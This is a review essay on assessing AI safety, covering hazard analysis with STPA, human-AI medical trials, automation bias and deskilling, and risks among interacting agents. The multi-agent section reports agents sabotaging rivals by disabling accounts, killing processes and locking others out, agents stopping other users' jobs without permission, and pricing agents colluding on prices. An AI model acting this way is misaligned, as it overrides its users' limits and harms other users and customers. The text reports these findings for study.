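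Finally, the analyst turns the findings into requirements. Doshi and colleagues derive two. First, an email about a change may include only essential details of the event, such as its time, place and title, and no private information unless the user has authorised it. Second, whenever the agent changes an event, it must promptly tell everyone else attending. At least two more can be drawn from the longer table. The agent must check that a change has succeeded before announcing it*, and it must not move events the user has marked as fixed*.

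### Turning requirements into rules

A language model may misread or ignore a requirement written in English. Doshi and colleagues therefore rewrite their requirements as rules that separate software can enforce by intercepting each tool call before it takes effect.

Their privacy rule governs the flow of data. The details of an event are private to the people attending it, anything derived from private information is at least as private, and no email may contain information its recipient isn't allowed to see. Bob may therefore read about his own meeting but not about the treatment, which he isn't attending. Applying the rule requires only the guest list for each event, not a judgment about which illnesses are embarrassing.

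Taken literally, the rule would also block the new time, since the agent chose 3 pm because of the treatment. Somebody has to be able to release such information, and Doshi and colleagues' formal model allows this.

The notification rule concerns the order in which the agent uses its tools. After each attempt to change an event, the agent must immediately send one email to every attendee. As written, the rule applies even if the change fails, which is the problem in the third row of the table.

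The enforcing software would sort actions into four groups:

- It blocks some outright, such as sending private data by email.
- It requires others, such as notifying people after a change.
- It lets some through without asking, such as the first notification to each person.
- It asks the user about the rest, for example whether to include a private detail in an email.

The developer can decide how strictly to apply this. A cautious developer could forbid all emails once the agent has listed the events, so that it can't leak private details by email. But the agent presumably has to list the events to find a clash, so this would also stop it from notifying anyone. A less drastic option is to remove unrelated events from the agent's working text before it writes the email.

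All of this requires labels on the data. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that makes such labels optional and advises developers not to trust them. Doshi and colleagues want to require labels for what a tool can do, whether its data are confidential and whether anyone has verified its output. A company can probably trust the labels on tools it built, but tools from an open marketplace would need some form of certification.

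To check the design, the researchers described it in Alloy, a language for logical models, and had the software search every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed length. It quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email when the rules were absent, but found none when they were applied. Under the rules, the agent could still create an event, move it and notify attendees. These results cover only sequences up to the length searched, and they assume that the labels are right and the rules are enforced. The team has not yet built the software that would intercept a real agent's actions, or tested how often users would have to answer questions.

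Doshi and colleagues deliberately chose a narrow agent. They argue that if an agent can do almost anything, it is hard to say precisely what it must not do.

### Case studies in medicine and film

The calendar agent is a teaching example, but Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied STPA to three real uses of AI. They drew three boundaries for each case, making nine control diagrams. They then turned what they learned into PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for people without safety training.

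One case is an early warning system for sepsis in premature babies, under development in the Netherlands. A fairly simple statistical model estimates the likelihood of late-onset sepsis before doctors suspect it, so they can start tests sooner. The analysis lists four losses: death or injury of a baby, wasted time, damage to the doctor's reputation and loss of patient privacy.

The three boundaries for this system cover data collection, model development and use on the ward. When preparing the data, the team could choose variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. A model trained on these might do very well on past records but give little early warning, because it would have learned to detect cases that doctors already suspect. During development, the team could produce a model whose output doctors cannot interpret. On the ward, a doctor who does not understand why the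 alarm went off might order the wrong test.

Rismani and colleagues also had to work out whether the alarm is feedback that helps the doctor decide or a control action that the doctor must follow. It is feedback if doctors are free to ignore it, and a control action if the hospital requires them to act on it. The software is the same in both cases, but when doctors are required to act, a false alarm is itself an unsafe control action, and their judgement no longer protects the baby from it.

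In the second case, a Canadian team is developing a system that learns how much insulin each diabetic patient needs and gives it automatically, with no person approving the dose. The controllers are the learning algorithm and the pump. The third case concerns artists who use image generators to make storyboards for video. Deaths are unlikely here, so the losses include creativity, diversity and reputation. The hazards often come from the company that makes the generator. For example, an analyst responsible for ethical review might not have time to examine a dataset before the launch date.

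A common cause across the cases was missing feedback between the teams in charge of different parts of development. For example, the people building a model often used data that another group had already collected, and the two groups gave each other no feedback. Rismani and colleagues argue that analysts can look for new hazards over time by updating the diagrams as people, models and institutions change.

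These studies show that the steps of STPA work for quite different kinds of AI, but the same researcher carried out all three and the co-authors reviewed the results, so we can't tell how much depends on the analyst. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts' values affect what they find. Describing relationships as control and feedback also leaves out much of how people work together, such as a nurse persuading a doctor to look again. A company could use a poor analysis to make an unsafe product look respectable.

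### What practitioners thought of it

A method has to appeal to the people who would use it. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people, from six companies, whose work involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer spent about five minutes introducing each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then asked how the methods might apply to AI.

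Most liked the structure, since they had been using a mix of literature reviews, brainstorming and tests devised for each product. Several liked that STPA starts from the people affected. FMEA was more familiar than STPA. Some said their colleagues tended to look for a single chain of causes and would struggle to think about a whole system.

They also raised practical objections. They were unsure where to set the boundary for something like ecological harm, or how to analyse a general-purpose model with no defined use. One research scientist said it was very difficult even to get colleagues to write down a model of their entire system. A product manager thought companies would have to "hire an entirely new type of person". Companies rewarded product teams for launching things, and some let the teams choose whether to have an ethical review. The participants wanted concrete evidence that STPA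 worked before exploring it further.

First impressions after five minutes are weak evidence about a method that takes weeks to learn. The interviews also took place in summer 2022, before ChatGPT, and mostly with employees of large technology companies. But the objection about general-purpose models has since become more important. The practical answer seems to be analysing each deployment separately, as Doshi and colleagues do. The model's developer then has much less to analyse than the companies that use it.

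Rismani and colleagues also object that neither method can determine whether a technology is good for society. The methods might make software that classifies people by gender slightly safer without addressing whether anyone should automate that classification. This limit is built into STPA's definition of a hazard. Leveson and Thomas exclude any state that the system must be in to do its job, because otherwise "aircraft in flight" would count as a hazard and nobody would build aircraft. If the people affected object to the job itself, they have to say so before the analysis starts. Whether STPA will sometimes reveal that using AI was a bad idea, as Dobbe hopes, therefore depends on who chooses the losses.

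### Automating the analysis

STPA takes a lot of work. For the calendar agent, two actions by one controller already produced eight entries, and each may need several loss scenarios. Language models could speed this up, but they can invent safety standards or write requirements too vague to test.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha et al., 2026) describes a tool in which a language model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary software then creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill in each one or explain why it does not apply. Eight automatic checks test for faults such as unverified standards, missing confidence levels and vague words like "adequate". If an analysis fails, the tool will not produce a PDF or email it unless an engineer gives a written reason for overriding the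 check.

The researchers gave five language models the same descriptions of an automatic brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o found an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 found 183. Repeated runs of the same model mostly gave similar numbers, so the choice of model affected the count far more than chance did. Of these studies, this one most clearly measures how much an STPA can depend on who or what carries it out. No safety engineers scored the analyses, so the study does not show which model's lists were better. The longer lists may contain more real hazards, more repetition or both.

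Tetteh and colleagues then had the tool analyse itself, to see whether it would rediscover eight rules for its own management, such as logging every use of the model. Two stronger models together found all eight, and two weaker ones found three. In an early experiment, the tool had seemed to find all eight only with its most detailed instructions. When the team repeated this under controlled settings, the weaker pair found six rules with no special instructions and three with the full instructions. The team reported that the early result had not replicated, and concluded that counting such matches is a poor way to judge the instructions.

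They also gave the tool 20 requests designed to elicit bad behaviour, such as made-up citations. Adding 21 specific rules about how to do STPA raised its average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. General advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

The automatic checks mostly concern form, and they cannot detect what the language model left out when it wrote the control structure. The software creates an entry only for each action in that structure. If the model leaves out the calendar program that adds details to emails, the software will create no entries for it, and the finished table will still look complete.

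### Probabilities and proof

STPA identifies what could go wrong in the worst case but doesn't estimate how likely it is. This is partly a strength, since one interviewee pointed out that nobody knew whether some harms were 10% or 90% likely. But it also makes it harder to choose which of 183 unsafe control actions to address first, or to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adds measurements to STPA through simulation. It studies a delivery drone that learned to fly by trial and error, so its decisions are hard to separate into individual instructions. The paper therefore divides the mission into phases, lists the unsafe control actions for avoiding obstacles, and tests the drone in increasingly difficult conditions to find out when those actions occur. The drone avoided a tree every time in still air, 95% of the time in a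 wind of 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s.

The drone was supposed to stay at least 25 centimetres from any obstacle, but the hazard analysis showed that it broke this limit even in still air. The success rate alone would have hidden this hazard, because in still air the drone always reached its target. It had avoided a loss by luck or by a small margin.

The researchers nevertheless conclude that the drone is safe in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, provided the obstacles resemble those in training. This seems inconsistent with their own analysis, in which the drone violated a safety constraint in still air and failed about one attempt in 20 at that wind speed. They propose retraining it with more wind and a penalty for flying too close, but do not report whether this worked. They acknowledge that their tests can miss rare failures and that a simulation may differ from a real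 forest.

None of these studies measured whether analysing a deployment with STPA reduced the harm it caused. Such evidence would be slow to collect because serious accidents are rare, and hard to interpret because organisations that do hazard analysis are probably more careful in other ways too. Leveson and Thomas mention comparisons in which analysts studied a system without knowing that it had already been in an accident, and only those who used STPA found the cause. Researchers could run a quicker test by repeating this with AI systems that have since failed, giving some teams STPA, some FMEA and some an afternoon with no set method, and counting how many in each group found what went wrong.

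## Testing the AI together with the people who use it

A hazard analysis can list "the doctor signs a letter with the wrong dose" as an unsafe control action, but estimating how often doctors will do it requires giving them the program and checking what they sign. Such tests belong to the layer that Weidinger and colleagues call human interaction.

A model's score on a medical exam is a poor substitute for testing the model with patients. An exam question contains the facts needed to answer it, and often a list of possible answers. A patient at home has to decide which symptoms to mention, work out which part of the reply matters, and act on it. A mistake at any of these points can leave the patient with the wrong care, however good the model is.

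### How to test the pair

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs) help people decide what to do about a medical problem. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, who each played the patient in up to two of ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice.

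The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or trusted websites such as the NHS's. People without a chatbot still look things up, so a comparison with people who had no help would have made the chatbots seem more useful than they are.

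Three doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life, since real patients have to work out what is worth mentioning.

Bean and colleagues preregistered the trial by publishing their design and planned analysis before collecting data. This made it harder to search the results for a flattering comparison among the two outcomes, three models and ten scenarios. After technical faults forced them to replace some participants, they changed their rule for when to stop collecting data, and they reported the change.

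They also kept the conversations. Without them, nobody could tell whether the model gave bad advice or the user ignored good advice. Many trials may be less informative on this point. *Trends in AI and Human-AI Interaction in Clinical Trials* (2026) warns that registry records may not consistently specify how clinicians or patients interact with the AI.

### Where the information was lost

The models did much better alone than with people. The control group was also clearly better at naming conditions than the people using models. Its score was 47%, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*.

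| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | 47% | about 43% |

Some users never gave the models all the relevant information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the user's first message left out important details. In seven of those 16, the user added more symptoms later. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model.

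More information was lost between the models' replies and the users' final answers. At most 34.5% of final answers included a relevant condition, so in about half of the cases where the model had mentioned one, the user's answer left it out. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which only 34% were correct, and users were not very good at picking out the correct ones.

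Two people described similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o, including a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got advice to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which a doctor would probably have asked about.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, and people named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list had more chances to be right. The gap was about 12 percentage points for the choice of care, which matters more to a patient. The models' own answers on this were wrong in over 40% of cases, so better communication between people and models would not have been enough to ensure the right choice.

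Tests without human participants did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions from MedQA, the exam benchmark, on the same conditions. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right. The team also replaced the participants with a language model told to act as a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

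### Whether newer models close the gap

The three models were already old when the trial was published. Newer ones are much more capable, but no published trial seems to have repeated the design with 2026 models. The closest may be a trial by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which finished in July 2025. It enrolled 6,360 people and compared an AI chatbot with ordinary internet search. The chatbot was DeepSeek, according to a copy of the registration on the website Syfrah. The results do not appear to be public yet.

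*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on how to get the missing information from people. The researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to describe their symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user before offering up to five possible diagnoses. The researchers compared the chatbots' answers with diagnoses that 1,228 participants later reported receiving from a clinician. The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average. A fixed list of standard medical questions worked about as well as letting the model choose its own.

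This suggests that developers can recover much of the information users leave out. But the study measured whether the AI's list contained the right diagnosis, not whether the user then went to the right place, so as much may still be lost between the AI's answer and the user's decision as before.

Most other recent tests of consumer health AI did not involve users. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, researchers gave OpenAI's health product, launched in January 2026, 60 written cases in 16 variations each. The product recommended less urgent care than needed in 52% of the emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such failures depend partly on the format of the test questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) identifies a "preformulation gap" between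 the tidy cases in benchmarks and what patients actually say. Both arguments support testing with real users, but neither paper reports such a test.

### Automation bias

Doctors know much better than patients what to tell a model, but they can still accept a bad answer through *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and inserted serious errors into the other group's. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, although all the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

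*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. All 72 physicians saw six cases, three of them with deliberately wrong advice. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light that combined the ratings of three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The added information helped, but the wide interval leaves the size of the benefit uncertain, and the lights would help less with errors that all three models shared.

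### Overreliance and loss of skill

Automation bias is one form of overreliance. Another is becoming unable to work without the AI, which can happen even if the AI is always right. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In their second experiment, 585 people worked on fraction problems, about half of them with help from GPT-5, which had the correct solutions. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave both groups three more problems. The people who had used AI solved 71% of these, and the control group solved 77%.

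Most people with the AI (61%) said they had mainly asked it for answers, and this group solved only 65% of the problems. Those who asked for hints did about as well as the control group. This comparison is weaker than the main one because people chose how to use the AI, but the groups had scored similarly on a test beforehand. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked for more help when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone.

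An earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues found a much larger difference, 57% against 74%. But they had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. Weak participants with AI could reach three by copying its answers, so the weak participants excluded were mostly from the control group. To fix this, the second experiment tested participants before anyone had access to the AI, and the effect shrank to 6 percentage points.

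These participants had missed some practice, but experienced professionals may also lose a skill they already have. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. According to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards.

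The study compared only the three months before AI was introduced with the three months after, as HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* explains, and it did not randomly assign patients to the two periods. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies, a lower share than before they had it. Either the loss of skill outweighed the AI's help, or the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a separate colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results reassuring. It is therefore still unclear whether AI erodes this skill. In *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies*, The Decoder reports that Omer Ahmad of University College London recommends regular practice without AI, which seems sensible in the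 meantime.

### Where AI improved decisions

AI can also make people's decisions much better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students who used a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In a case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with the model were right and none of the others were. The study had only 68 students, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Unlike most of the public, medical students have learned which details matter and can judge whether a suggested diagnosis fits.

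The largest test in real clinics had less clear-cut results. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers, who deliver much of the country's primary care, used the same electronic records with or without AI advice. The researchers randomised the 103 officers rather than the patients, because an officer who saw both groups could apply what they had learned from the AI to patients treated without it.

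The AI read the notes as the officer wrote them and showed a green, yellow or red signal, so the officer didn't have to think of a question to ask it. Reviewers judged that officers with the AI recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan more often than officers without it. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the AI and 2.0% of patients whose officers didn't. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

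Part of the reason may have been that the officers relied too little on the advice, a problem that a trial testing only for automation bias would have missed. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed it fully in only 19.5% and partly in 57.3%. The experts thought the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified in 72% of cases.

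### What a human reviewer adds

Organisations often promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person checks the AI's decisions before they take effect. The protection this gives depends on how many errors the person catches.

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions and 1% of them, or 100, are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors leaves 20. If the reviewer grows complacent and catches only 40%, 60 errors reach the public, three times as many, even though the AI is no worse and the organisation can still truthfully report that a person checks every decision.

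A better model might not solve this. If an update halves the errors from 100 to 50, but the reviewer is so impressed that they become less careful and catch 40% of errors instead of 80%, 30 errors get through instead of 20. Reviewers can also make things worse by overruling the AI when it is right. If the careful reviewer wrongly changes just 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions, that adds 99 errors to the 20 they missed, for a total of 119, compared with 100 if there were no reviewer. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists with AI read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and both did worse than the AI alone.

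An organisation that relies on a reviewer should therefore measure both how many errors the reviewer catches and how many good decisions they spoil. It could mix cases with known answers into the reviewer's normal work, with a safeguard to stop the planted errors from affecting anyone. The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones. Half of the cases in the trial with ChatGPT-5.1 came with wrong advice, and people who see errors that often probably stay more alert than people who see one in a hundred cases. The organisation would also need to repeat the test after some months, because a new reviewer has had little time to become complacent or lose the skill needed to check the AI's work.

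### Limits of these trials

The cost depends mostly on what the researchers measure. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, a total of about £3,000, though doctors' and researchers' time would have added much more. Paying people to imagine an illness is cheap, but these participants do not feel the pain or fear that might change what they ask. Agweyu and colleagues studied real patients and had to follow up by telephone. They designed their trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

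Most of the trials are also short. Liu and colleagues' experiments took about 15 minutes, and the Kenyan trial followed patients for 14 days, so neither could show how using AI every day for five years affects someone.

Models also change faster than journals publish studies of them. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024, and *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* appeared in February 2026, 16 months later. The Kenyan trial was published 11 months after its last enrolment. Findings about people may last longer than findings about a particular model, since patients will probably go on leaving out symptoms whichever chatbot they use. But a chatbot that asks better questions can reduce the effect of those omissions, so even these findings need rechecking.

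Developers could do much of this testing themselves before releasing a model. Bean and colleagues have published their scenarios and data, so a developer could repeat the trial with a new model and compare the results. The developer would also need some new scenarios, because the published ones may be in the model's training data.

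## Assessing groups of interacting AI agents

The patients in these trials each talked to one chatbot. If many patients instead send agents to book appointments at the same full clinic, one agent's actions affect which appointments the others can get. Testing each agent alone would not reveal this effect.

A group of agents can also fail at a task that a single agent could do with the same information. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two possible investments. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also knew facts that favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. After a discussion, most groups chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, while groups of Mythos 5, the best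 model, chose correctly about 85% of the time.

Developers rarely publish tests of interacting AI agents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson looked for them in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Apart from some basic tests of Anthropic's Opus 5, Anderson found only one, in which agents run competing businesses.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

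*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies group failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* happens when agents share a goal but their actions do not fit together. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as American drivers do, and another to pull over to the left, an Indian convention. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Either rule works if everyone follows it, so testing either agent alone would not have revealed the problem.

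Hammond and colleagues use *conflict* to mean that agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for someone without being worse for anyone else. It does not require hostility. They give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Suppose Ana and Ben each have an assistant that could do this. The scores below show how good an evening each of them has.

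| | Ben's agent books one table | Ben's agent books all it can |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent books one table | Ana 3, Ben 3 | Ana 1, Ben 4 |
| Ana's agent books all it can | Ana 4, Ben 1 | Ana 2, Ben 2 |

Ana has a better evening if her agent books all it can, whatever Ben's agent does (she scores 4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1). The same is true for Ben. If both agents serve their users faithfully, both users therefore score 2, when both could have scored 3. Making the agents more loyal would not help, but a cancellation fee might, because it would change the scores.

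Some conflicts between agents are much more severe. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite a program, each in a different programming language, without telling any copy about the others. The agents soon began to sabotage one another by disabling rival accounts, writing scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and disguising their own code as a rival's. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of these one agent had first locked the others out.

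*Collusion* is cooperation that people do not want, such as sellers keeping prices high at their customers' expense. Many German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms in 2017, and Hammond and colleagues report that margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) adds that margins rose when both competitors used such software, but not when only one did.

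### A team in which nobody checks the whole

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that had the same job. In one task, the agents had to build software that reads a patient's record and decides whether to treat the patient for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. The researchers made it impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which one to sacrifice. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27, which alone would bring the average cost to $1,445.

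In each team, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts and assigned each to a coder agent. All nine agents used the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and no more than about 5 points for the two weaker models.

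A second task was to recommend news articles without promoting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A company that tested its team only on the news task could have badly misjudged how the same model would handle sepsis.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished software on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The evidence has some weaknesses. The language model that identified the behaviours from the transcripts had access to the outcome of each run. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap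 only for Opus 4.7.

The researchers then tried to make the teams behave more like single agents. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to check for safety. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either.

Appointing one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a safety specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. On the sepsis task, this combination brought the teams back into the range of the single agents. On the news task, it worked for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. The specification alone seems to have made each coder more cautious, but it did not make agents test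 more.

The study treats the single agent's choice as the right one, but a higher safety score is not always better. Software that treated every patient, at $4,000 each, would catch every case of sepsis. The gap shows that teams gave more weight to cost than single agents did. It does not by itself show which choice a hospital would want, though few hospitals would accept a 59-point drop.

### One agent each, or one agent for everyone

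The agents in those teams worked for the same employer, whereas Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each served a different user but had to share a limited resource. Their 77 scenarios covered four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers trying to get code accepted before a deadline, patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups sharing a food order or a booking.

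In each setting, they compared separate agents with a *coordinator*, a single agent that acted for everyone. The separate agents could message each other in some runs but not in others. The coordinator did better than the separate agents in all four settings. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of them, with messages allowed:

| Shared resource | What the researchers measured | Coordinator | Separate agents |
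|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of completed work, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Code queue | Value of accepted code, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the fourth setting, one user in each group made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

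The reasons differed between settings. With the computing budget, many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs in which this happened usually scored higher, so anyone measuring only the total value of the work would have missed this interference.

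In the group orders, the problem was often timing. Someone had almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of runs that agent placed the order before the message reached its working text. Of the Opus 5 runs that had failed, 73% succeeded when software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46% when they were rerun without changes. Letting only a lead agent place the order worked hardly any better than rerunning, although adding a lead had helped a lot with the computing budget.

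More communication did not always help either. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded 81% of the time without direct messages and 69.5% with them, perhaps because they could already share information through patient notes. Better instructions helped most. Paliskara and colleagues told the separate agents to book urgent patients that day rather than offer an alternative, to act on information from relatives, and to finish booking before ending a call. Their success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The coordinator did not get these instructions, though, and might have improved with them too.

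Using a coordinator is possible only if everyone trusts the same agent with their information and accepts its priorities. That may be reasonable for colleagues who share a budget, but not for rival companies.

### Price collusion and what weakens it

Sellers can collude *tacitly*, by keeping prices high without agreeing to. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) reported that pricing agents in a simulated market did this without instructions to collude. The wording of their prompts affected how high prices went, but prices stayed above the competitive level.

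The agents in such experiments are usually identical or nearly so. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the agents differ. They began with a standard economic model in which two sellers each either keep to a high price or undercut the other. If either undercuts, both charge the competitive price from then on.

Suppose each seller earns 10 a month while both keep the price high. A seller who undercuts earns 14 that month, but only 8 a month afterwards. Let δ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a seller gives to next month's profit compared with this month's. Keeping the price high pays if

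10 / (1 − δ) ≥ 14 + 8δ / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 2/3. Both sellers have to be this patient, so one impatient seller is enough to end the collusion. The model also predicts that collusion is harder if one seller has poor data on the other's prices, because that seller cannot reliably tell when to retaliate.

Keppo and colleagues tested both predictions with agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. They used the prompt to set how far ahead each agent looked, and also varied the number of sellers and the size of the model.

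| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to data | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one using a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Both predictions were right about the direction of the change but less accurate about its size, since a completely short-sighted seller should have brought the price down to the competitive level. Using models of different sizes gave almost no protection, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

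Anthropic reports an apparently conflicting result, in which three to eight agents in a simulated market matched prices to the penny even without a private channel. But sellers with identical costs might also arrive at the same price by competing. Keppo and colleagues therefore looked for prices that were both stable and above the competitive level, whereas Anthropic does not say how high the matched prices were. The evidence of collusion was much clearer when Anthropic's agents had a private channel, because they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

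### Which theories can be tested

Keppo and colleagues' model is useful partly because the experiments could have contradicted it. Most recent frameworks for interacting AI are harder to test.

Hammond and colleagues mainly offer a classification, but they also predict that miscoordination will become less of a problem as models improve, whereas conflict and collusion may get worse. The results so far are mixed. Stronger models were better at pooling facts in Anthropic's groups of four, but the most capable model had the largest gap on the sepsis task, where the whole team shared a goal. In the fight over programming languages, a case of conflict, newer models were more likely to make peace.

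*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) divides risks by the size of the group and proposes ways to measure them. One measure is "contagion velocity", the time an error takes to reach half the agents. Researchers could use it to test the paper's claim that errors spread faster in densely connected groups. The paper's central idea, that a group becomes unstable beyond some boundary, can't be tested yet because nobody has specified the boundary. Bisconti and colleagues describe the framework as preliminary.

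*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) works through imagined cases in an electricity grid and a welfare system, and provides a notation for drawing how agents interact. This could help an analyst list hazards, but it does not predict how often they will occur.

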